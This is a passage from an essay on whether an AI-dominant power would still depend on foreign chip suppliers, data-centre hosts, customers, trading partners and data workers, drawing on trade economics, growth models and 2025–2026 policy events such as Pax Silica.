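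Japan has tried withholding chip materials. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work before 1945, it tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korean chipmakers used. It denied that the two were connected. Shipments slowed, but the chip factories kept running. South Korean firms bought some supplies through other countries and began making more of their own. Japanese suppliers lost some of their market because of the controls. Japan lifted them in March 2023, after a new South Korean president had offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. If the controls contributed to that offer, they took nearly four years and a change of government to work.

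### How long it takes to replace a supplier

Past attempts are the best guide to how long it would take to replace foreign factories. TSMC, the world's most experienced chipmaker, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took about four and a half years, even though TSMC already ran the same process in Taiwan. The first AI chips made in Arizona, in 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

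EUV lithography took much longer. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the machines in volume around 2019. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. By early 2025, Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The official target for usable chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

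AI could speed up the design of a rival machine, but engineers would still have to build it, run wafers through it and find out why any failed. Money would be a smaller obstacle. TSMC invested $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and an AI-dominant power could presumably afford several times that. It would also have some time, because chips already in data centres keep running for years. If suppliers stopped selling, its AI would still grow at first, but more slowly. ASML could disrupt chip factories on the power's own soil sooner by withholding spare parts and repair engineers.

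Seizing a chip factory would be a poor substitute for buying its chips, at least during the transition. An invader of Taiwan would still need imported chemicals and cooperative engineers, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the factory's machines remotely. If automation became broad enough, the invader might no longer need the engineers, but by then it could probably build its own factory.

The dominant power's exposure would again depend on which power it is. The United States and all of these suppliers rely on each other. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that contain American technology. China has been cut off from the best machines and many of the best chips, so it could hardly become dominant without first replacing or bypassing most of this chain. Its former suppliers would then have little left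 to withhold. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would contain the whole chain, and the bargaining would take place among its members.

### What Pax Silica shows about American needs

The American government has publicly acknowledged that it needs foreign suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, its AI supply-chain group, with a declaration that Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom also signed. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* suggests that Washington chose members largely for what they could supply. Japan and South Korea have chipmaking skill, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and capital. Taiwan, the most important supplier, was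 taking part in April 2026 but had not signed.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage" partnerships, "intend" to strengthen cooperation, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no budgets, deadlines or penalties. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reported that, before the EU joined in June, the European Commission assured member states that the text was "not legally binding" and did not affect the EU's export controls. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The EU has the only maker of EUV machines, but it still needs chips that other countries make with them.

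On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which outlines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and proposes five working groups. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign it. The State Department said that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

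A government courting partners has reason to exaggerate how much it needs them, and it loses nothing by making statements like these. Its conduct is better evidence. The Netherlands at first declined to sign, and American officials kept pressing it until it did, which suggests they put a high value on ASML. But the United States is also working to need its suppliers less. In January 2026 it agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, and Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of investment in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan used its leverage to get a better tariff, but the promised investment would help move the chip production behind that leverage to the United States.

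Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, as complaining that opponents use dependency "as a leash". He was defending a policy aimed largely at China, but a government that sees dependency this way is unlikely to accept depending on its allies for longer than it must.

Critics doubt that the group gives its smaller members much. CEPA's *Pax Silica* criticises its vague commitments and unclear membership rules, and notes that Washington asked partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China for a 25 per cent fee. Before the EU joined, France described the project as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Jeffrey Bean is more sympathetic in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He agrees that even the United States could not secure the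 supply chain alone, but he found few tangible results after the June summit. Pax Silica is therefore decent evidence that the present leader wants foreign help, but it does little to show that its partners can get much in return.

### Data centres on foreign soil

American companies also build data centres abroad, partly because they cannot get enough sites and electricity at home. Leicht explains in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that foreign governments can offer land, money, power and a public willing to tolerate the buildings. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could get a gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) running in one to two years would have something to bargain with. Companies may also want to spread their computers across several countries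 in case American voters or politicians turn against them.

The UAE has plenty of energy and investment money, and it already runs large data centres. In May 2025 it and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But Leicht thinks the UAE could not ask for much in return, because it struggled even to persuade Washington to let it import the chips.

Norway could offer cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate near Narvik, in the far north, where OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in 2025. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn, and Leicht describes the site as now a Microsoft project. OpenAI also pulled back from a similar plan in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Neither country seems to have been able to hold OpenAI to its original plan.

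Countries that host data centres start in a weak position because the company can build in a neighbouring country instead and get much the same work done. A host's position improves once the building is full of expensive chips, since it can then cut off the electricity or impose new conditions. The company can respond by moving the computing to other sites, if it has spare capacity, and by sending no new chips, which would leave the host with an outdated data centre after a few years. Some hosts may try to secure guaranteed access to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, before they allow construction, but they would have to trust the company to keep its promise.

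Data centres abroad are also exposed to attack. They are large and easy to find, and an enemy can shut one down by hitting its power supply or cooling without touching the computers. Sites in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. During the war with Iran in 2026, ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Helberg said in March that "chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" had become the battlefield, and promised to reaffirm American ties with the UAE. The attacker, rather than the host, holds the power to threaten the site. Such a threat may bring the host more attention and protection in the short run, but in the longer run it gives the owner a reason to build somewhere safer.

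### How long the need would last

Leicht's case for bottlenecks is strongest in a close race. He imagines the United States barely ahead of China around 2028, needing much better models to make up for its smaller industrial base. German or Japanese factories might then decide the outcome, and Washington would have good reason to offer AI and military protection in exchange for access to them. An AI-dominant power has, by definition, already won that race. It could still benefit from foreign factories, but it would be under less pressure to obtain them quickly. Leicht urges middle powers to negotiate as early as they can because he expects the terms they are offered to get worse.

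He also concedes that none of these positions is permanent, since equipment can become obsolete and rivals can end a country's hold on a bottleneck. Holding such a position gives a country time and money to find its next specialism. South Korea or the Netherlands might manage that, since both have skilled engineers and rich companies. It would be harder if AI learned each new specialism faster than people could.

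The obvious objection to Leicht's strategy is that AI would expand the leaders' own industry too. He replies that the middle powers may keep a place through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. They also start with a large share of the world's factories. Comparative advantage explains why a dominant power might keep buying German machines. But a buyer can gain from a purchase and still manage quite well without it, and Germany's leverage would depend on how badly the dominant power would manage without those machines.

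Robots that could build more robots would weaken his case further. Suppose a dominant power's automated industry began at a tenth of the size it needed and used its output to expand. It would have to double a little more than three times. Foreign factories would be useful for just over three years if each doubling took a year, and for nearly 17 if each took five. Nobody knows which doubling time is closer to the truth, because no industry today can reproduce itself without people.

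China would start this process with an advantage. It produces nearly 30 per cent of global manufacturing output, and it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The United States would have more reason to use its allies' factories while it expanded its own.

Even a largely self-sufficient industry might lack a few parts. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a factory on the Moon that could copy itself from lunar materials. The group thought it might make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components, with the most difficult ones, such as electronics, coming from Earth. If an automated economy with the same gap doubled in size every year, its demand for foreign chips would double too. Suppliers would gain leverage until the dominant power could make the chips itself, so it would have a strong reason to work on that problem first.

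Advanced chipmaking may well be among the last industries to be fully automated. Robots already carry wafers around modern plants, but technicians install and repair the machines, and much of their skill comes from practice. The experience of Arizona and China's EUV project suggests that suppliers of these chips and machines could keep real leverage for five to ten years if AI did not speed up the work. AI would almost certainly speed it up, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

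### Who could use this leverage

ASML, TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and several Japanese suppliers hold the strongest positions, but their governments can control their sales abroad by granting or refusing export licences, as the Dutch government has done with sales to China. Nearly all of these countries are rich. Leicht acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries usually lack assets this important, although he sees a possible role for India in making medicines.

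Ordinary citizens have had little say so far. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining Pax Silica without a debate in the European Parliament. Steve Howell, a left-wing critic of the project, could find only one mention of it in the British Parliament, a written question about whether the government would support and fund it (*Pax Silica*, 2026). The Foreign Office replied that Britain had signed but paid nothing. Voters in these countries could still demand a share of whatever their governments obtain, through taxes on the chip companies or cheaper access to AI.

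The people who work in the plants have a more direct claim, but automation has already weakened it. In July 2024 thousands of members of Samsung's largest union stopped work over pay. Samsung reported no disruption to production, though it had reason to play down the effect. The strikers went back to work about a month later without an agreement.

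## Would the dominant power need foreign customers and trading partners?

Foreign populations also matter to a rich country as customers. A common argument is that an automated economy would still need them, because machines earn no wages and someone must buy the output. If so, foreign customers could threaten to stop buying, as the railwaymen threatened to stop work.

### Who would buy the output?

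Every sale gives someone an income equal to the price, so the people, companies and government of a country together receive enough to buy everything it produces. Automation changes who gets that income. Suppose an economy makes goods worth $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of that in wages. If machines replaced all the workers, the $60 billion would go to the machines' owners. Shops that served wage earners would lose most of their business, but the owners could buy more machines, houses or yachts, and the state could tax them to pay for weapons, research or pensions. The mix of goods would change, but total output would not necessarily fall.

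Writers on empire debated more than a century ago whether an industrial power needs foreign customers. J. A. Hobson, a British economist, claimed in *Imperialism* (1902) that Britain sought colonies partly because its workers were too poor to buy what its factories could make. He thought a fairer distribution of income at home would remove the need. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist, went further in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), arguing that capitalism could keep growing only by selling to people outside the capitalist system. Her opponent Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a Ukrainian economist, had imagined an economy in which one remaining worker tended machines that made more machines and goods for their owners. Luxemburg thought it absurd to build machines only to build more machines. But a government that wanted military strength or a head start in space would have many uses for the machines.

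The argument for needing foreign customers is stronger in the short run. If owners hoard their income, goods go unsold and factories cut production, as in a recession. Foreign buyers can make up the difference. In China, for example, households spend an unusually small share of national income, and the country's goods trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025. But a government can replace missing customers with its own spending. During the Second World War, the United States stopped making civilian cars and at the peak spent about two-fifths of its output on the military, while the economy grew quickly. An AI-dominant power that lost its export markets could make a similar switch, probably with better planning.

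The dominant power would export mainly to pay for copper, chipmaking equipment or whatever else it lacked. If it wanted nothing from abroad, it would have no use for foreign money, so its need for foreign customers can be no stronger than its need for imports.

### Robots and farmers

A simple example shows how an AI-dominant power might gain from comparative advantage. Suppose it has 10,000 robots, each of which can make 10 chips or 5 units of food a day. A poor country has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make 0.1 chips or 1 unit of food a day. The robots are a hundred times better at making chips but only five times better at growing food. For each unit of food it grows, the power gives up 2 chips, while the poor country gives up only 0.1. Both sides therefore gain if they trade food at any price between 0.1 and 2 chips per unit.

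If the workers have other food to eat, they can sell 1,000 units of food at one chip each and get 1,000 chips, ten times what they could have made themselves. To grow that food itself, the power would have to take 200 robots off chipmaking and lose 2,000 chips. By buying it for 1,000, the power gains 1,000 chips a day, which is 1 per cent of the 100,000 it could make. With 100 times as many robots, the same trade would be worth 0.01 per cent of its capacity.

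| Price of a unit of food | Chips the country receives | Chips the power gains | Gain as a share of the power's capacity | Share with 100 times the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 chips | 100 | 1,900 | 1.9% | 0.019% |
| 1 chip | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 chips | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The country could therefore never cost the power more than 1.9 per cent of its capacity by refusing to sell, however well it bargained.

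Competition would probably push the price towards the bottom row. The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), points out that when one trading partner is much larger, it goes on making both goods, and its own costs set the price. Here, rival companies in the dominant power would bid for the food until it cost two chips, as much as growing it with robots. The farmers would then get twenty times the chips they could make themselves, but the power would lose nothing by ending the trade. If the power's government did all the buying, it could force the price down towards 0.1 chips. The farmers would then gain almost nothing from selling, but they would have the most leverage, because their refusal to sell would do the most damage.

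### Hirschman on unequal trade

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of inequality in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe as his main case. He was more interested in the influence a country gains when its partners fear that it will stop trading with them than in the strength it can gain from useful imports. That fear depends on how much they benefit from the trade and how hard it would be to find other buyers and sellers. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports.

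Germany often paid more than the world price for farm goods. In Hirschman's account, this increased its influence because exporters could not get such terms elsewhere and had reason to press their own governments to stay friendly with Germany. The farmers who sell food for two chips would be in a similar position. Their income would depend on a buyer that could stop buying without hurting itself, and could ask for military bases, votes at the United Nations or anything else in return for continuing.

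Hirschman later criticised his own account for leaving out the weaker side's response. In a 1978 essay he argued that a small country has a strong reason to concentrate on escaping its dependence, while the large country has many other concerns. This difference in attention has helped small countries in the past, but it might not help much against an AI-dominant power, which could have AI systems watch each trading partner as closely as it liked.

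### A ceiling on what work can earn

In the example, a day's farm work can never sell for more than two chips, because a fifth of a robot can do the same job. Restrepo applies this idea to a whole economy. In his model AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage, W, then has a ceiling:

W ≤ A × C

C is the amount of computing needed to reproduce the hardest work a person can do, and A is the extra output that one unit of computing would produce elsewhere in the economy. No employer would pay the person more than C times A, because it could use a machine instead. In the model, computing includes the energy and hardware needed for physical work.

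Restrepo explains why people would not keep any essential kind of work to themselves, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest they would. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if only people grew food, food would become scarce while the output of everything else expanded. Machines would eventually do some of the farming. People might keep less essential jobs in hospitality, crafts or live performance, but the same ceiling applies to their pay.

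Wages under this ceiling need not be low. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn more than before AI, because a few of them could go back to working the old way and produce as much as they used to. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If farmland is also scarce, farmers must compete for it with companies that can put robots on it. A poor country that let foreigners buy its land could leave its farmers with nowhere to farm.

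Even well-paid workers would have little leverage. If the world's machines could do 1,000 times as much work as all its people, labour's share of income would be at most about 0.1 per cent. That is a long way off. By Restrepo's figures, human brains together perform at least several thousand times as many calculations as the world's computers did in 2023, though estimates for the brain vary widely. In the meantime, people whose work AI cannot yet do might earn large premiums, which would disappear suddenly once AI could do it. A country might do well for some years by supplying the last kinds of work that machines could not do.

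Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in his automated economy "we would not be missed". He is describing a limit that the economy approaches over time, and he does not say when it would get there. In that limit, a strike by every worker outside the dominant power would barely reduce that power's output.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

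Tom Davidson, who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For decades leading economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, so a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects growth to speed up once machines can do both mental and physical work, because a country could turn its output into more machine workers, which would produce more output. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, its output after t years is

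Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k measures how strongly output speeds up growth. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output, everyone else together starts with 40, and k is 0.001. The leader then grows at first by 6 per cent a year and the others by 4 per cent.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
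| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can apply only until land, energy or some other physical limit slows growth. Many economists doubt that growth would speed up like this. In Restrepo's model it does not, because he takes the growth of computing power as given instead of letting a richer economy build computers faster. If two countries' computing power grew at the same steady rate, neither would outgrow the other. The disagreement is largely about how quickly an automated industry could double in size, which is still unknown.

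The leader in the table starts with more than half of world output, and Davidson argues that it would need that much to outgrow the rest of the world without trading. Countries that trade with each other can grow as if they were one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But AI might raise its share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent, close to Davidson's own estimate. China might also pass half if the best AI required a huge industrial build-up, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

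### The cost of cutting off trade

A leader above the threshold could still suffer badly if it stopped trading, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years, that is nearly half a century, which no government would accept. If output doubled every year, it would take about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell. Or it could keep trading and threaten to stop unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

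Davidson's example assumes that everyone suffers equally. Suppose instead that the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's fell only to two-thirds. A leader that started with 60 per cent of world output would end up with 43 per cent, and the others could then outgrow it. The makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines might be able to cause a loss on that scale during the transition. But losing access to the leader's AI could easily be worse for the rest of the world.

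The members of a bloc might also turn on one another afterwards. If 51 out of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a credible guarantee could hold a bloc together, and a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions or companies from breaking away.

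Davidson also considers what a leading country could do in space without trading partners. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that led for only a few decades might claim most of the rest, and it would then stay ahead even after other countries caught up with its technology. Whether it could claim more than its share depends on how strongly the others resisted and how much the first to arrive could take.

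### Would the leader's technology spread?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Copying a technology is usually faster than discovering it, which is one reason Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. A leader's companies would also spread its technology by selling it. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories. Those factories would then build the new robots, and others in Germany could learn to make them. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German factories might keep most of the profit, like the farmers who got two chips for their food.

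Washington could ban such sales, but it would have to override its own companies and give up a lot of income. Davidson therefore thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending the chip controls it already applies to authoritarian states.

A leader with a long enough head start might not need such a large effort. If AI made its research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers who needed two years to take apart a new robot and build their own would finish 200 years behind, measured at today's pace of research. Spying would also be harder, because AI systems would do the research and few people would know anything worth stealing. But followers would have AI of their own, and it should be at least as good at copying a machine as at inventing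 one. How well it did so would depend on whether the leader sold them its best models and how far behind the next-best supplier was. At that speed, a supplier six months behind would be 50 years behind at today's pace.

Chinese AI models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. One reason may be distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, though leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because American companies have become better at blocking distillation and the US government has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. These measures seem to slow the spread of AI capabilities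 by a few months at most. A delay of that length matters little at the present pace of AI research, but it would matter much more if progress became many times faster.

Automation may spread slowly to poorer countries even if nobody blocks it. ChatGDP, an economics blog, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. In the blog's model, if the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where they cost ten times as much relative to wages adopts them about ten years later.

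A fixed delay does more harm when growth is faster. A country ten years behind the leader has 82 per cent of the leader's income when growth is 2 per cent a year, but only 19 per cent when growth is 18 per cent. In ChatGDP's main scenario, a ten-year delay leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without it. This result depends on robots becoming able to do most physical work. Otherwise poorer countries could specialise in work that robots could not do, which the leader would need.

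### How the United States and China treat foreign customers

The American government currently wants foreigners to buy its AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes the administration's policy as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad, partly to keep other countries from depending on Chinese technology. In line with Hirschman's account of trade as a source of power, each sale gives Washington some influence over the buyer, whether or not the United States needs the money.

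American AI companies need revenue from abroad. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so each extra market helps pay for the next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use came from outside the United States. Use is only a loose guide to revenue, since many consumers pay nothing. A company that gave up its foreign sales while its rivals kept theirs would have less to spend on chips. This gives foreign customers some influence during a close race, but a dominant power's government could pay for the computers itself.

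In June 2026 the US government showed that it was willing to cut off foreign customers. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

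Accounts differ on how far the order went. Americans lost access too, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* implies that Washington kept foreigners away from Mythos for a couple of months from April. The article seems to combine the June order with Anthropic's own decision in April to offer an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June.

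American organisations got Mythos back first. On 26 June the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use it again (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The permission also covered their foreign employees, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after the controls ended. At that point Anthropic was still discussing with officials when more of its foreign partners could have Mythos.

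Washington was worried about hackers, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do to preserve an economic lead. It also lifted the restriction on Fable within three weeks, which suggests it did not want to lose the foreign market for long. But customers abroad had no say. They lost access the evening the order arrived, and Anthropic's account of how the controls ended mentions American agencies and companies but no foreign government. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, later said that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from Australia, Britain and its other close intelligence partners. If the government would cut off even these allies, countries with weaker ties to Washington are unlikely to be treated better.

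Chinese companies, by contrast, let anyone download most of their best models free. This has won them users around the world but little income. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Beijing may now want more control. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. It would ban the export of 14 of these and require a licence for the other 26. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, while the government took comments on the draft.

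If China became the dominant power, it could restrict its customers much as the United States has. But a foreign company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it on its own computers, whatever Beijing decides later, while a company that uses Claude through Anthropic's servers could be cut off. The downloaded model would soon fall behind the newest ones, but its users would have time to look for another supplier.

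## Would the dominant power need data from foreign populations?

AI companies get data as well as money from foreign customers, because they can use customers' conversations with one model to train the next. Other people abroad write the text that models learn from, label pictures, or film their own housework so that robots can copy it. If an AI-dominant power needed this data, an enormous number of people abroad would have something to withhold.

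Data differ from copper or food because using them does not use them up. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) calls data "nonrival", meaning that many firms can use the same copy. A company that has copied a country's newspapers needs that country again only if it wants new issues. The country's leverage therefore depends on a continuing flow of new data, and on how poorly a model would perform with only the data its owner already has.

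### Text and images

People all over the world produced the text and pictures used to train general-purpose models, and companies copied most of this material from public web pages. A website's owner can block future copying but cannot take back what has already been copied. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to sell its recordings of Māori speech to outside companies and built its own speech recognition instead. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, was still trained on 1,381 hours of audio from the internet that OpenAI had classed as Māori.

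Making a company delete its copies of people's data achieves little if it can keep the model it trained on them. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this practice data laundering. Governments can forbid it where they have jurisdiction. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete facial-recognition models along with the customers' photos used to train them. Foreigners depend on the dominant power's courts for such remedies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books in 2025 did not require it to delete any model and covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office.

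A shortage of new human writing once looked like a possible limit on AI training. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It also suggested ways around the shortage, including synthetic data, which is machine-generated training data. Kang and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic data by training more than a thousand models. Web text rephrased by a model was no better on its own than ordinary web text, but a mixture containing one-third rephrased text could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster.

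Models can also learn by trial and error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had practised on mathematics and programming problems and was rewarded for each answer that a program could confirm was right. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70, without human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. This works less well where no program can check the answer, as in diplomacy or fiction. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, so developers still need some human text, though they already have a great deal of it.

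A formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough idea of what losing part of the text would do:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimates a language model's error as E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. If a tenth of the text disappeared, the last term would rise by about 3 per cent. Losing half would raise it by 21 per cent, and losing nine-tenths would nearly double it. A model can therefore lose a lot of text before it gets much worse. However, the formula treats all text as interchangeable. A model trained without any Māori text could not write Māori, although its overall error would hardly change.

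### Paid data work

Companies also pay people to label, write and check data. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count of almost 500 companies in this business, at least 30 of which work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Much of the labour comes from poorer countries. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts average pay in Brazil at under $2 an hour.

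These workers are easier to replace than the railwaymen of French West Africa. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage. A worker in Nairobi told Arends that Meta stopped sending her team material that night. In April the team's employer, the outsourcing company Sama, announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended its contract. Earlier, in March 2023, a Kenyan judge temporarily blocked the dismissal of 260 Facebook moderators and the transfer of their work to another contractor, but Meta moved the work to West Africa, according to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*.

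Secrecy makes organising harder, since many workers do not know whom they work for and have signed non-disclosure agreements. Joan Kinyua worked in Kenya labelling street scenes for self-driving cars. She told the German news site Netzpolitik in *Versteckte Kosten von KI* that she assumed the scenes were American until she visited Berlin and recognised the yellow buses.

Kinyua is now president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which was founded in 2025 and campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements (Koebler, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). Moderators in Nairobi had formed a union two years earlier. In June 2026 the association and six other African groups asked the International Labour Organization for a binding treaty (HapaKenya, *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit*, 2026). The groups want disputes heard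 in the country where the work is done, and extra pay when companies train AI on workers' personal data. The network Data Workers United held its first event in late November, with over 100 people online, and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027 (*Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*). Organising across borders is the right response to employers who can move work between countries, but these groups are still very small.

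In the Philippines, a group of outsourcing employees has threatened a nationwide strike over job losses to AI, according to Daily Tribune's *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* (2026). The industry employs 1.9 million people, but the group expected just over 100 at its first assembly. Most of the industry's workers answer customers' calls, so a strike could give employers another reason to automate. The government would also struggle to bargain for the country's data workers, because its labour statistics do not show who they are, as an economist pointed out in SunStar's *PH needs to map workers powering AI, says expert*.

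Experts are harder to replace. Cook reports that one platform offers American doctors up to $180 an hour, compared with at most $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. The jobs are very different, but the gap suggests that the scarcest contributors are professionals, many of whom live in the country that leads in AI. Even they have less power than train drivers, who can stop the trains by striking. If every data worker stopped tomorrow, existing models would keep running, and only future models would be worse.

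### Records of use and data strikes

Every time people use an online service, they leave a record that the service's owner can learn from. Vincent, Li and colleagues define data leverage as the power that comes from technology's dependence on human data. Their framework includes the data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data, whether or not they stop using the service.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They removed the ratings of a random group, retrained the film recommendation system, and measured how far its recommendations fell back towards a plain list of the best-rated films.

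| Result of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personal recommendations lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by people not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In both cases the strikers suffered most, because the system no longer knew their tastes. With the larger dataset, recommendations for everyone else hardly changed. A boycott did far more harm to the company than a strike, so people's custom was worth much more to it than their data. When 30 per cent of users left altogether, the share of well-liked films that the system successfully recommended fell from 77.4 to 53.9 per cent, whereas a strike of the same size cut it only to 76.7 per cent.

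Strikers also did more harm to people like themselves than to other users. When half of the users under 18 withheld their ratings, recommendations worsened nine times as much for other under-18s as for everyone else. Similarly, if a country with its own language withheld its data, it might make a foreign AI worse for its own people while users in the dominant power hardly noticed.

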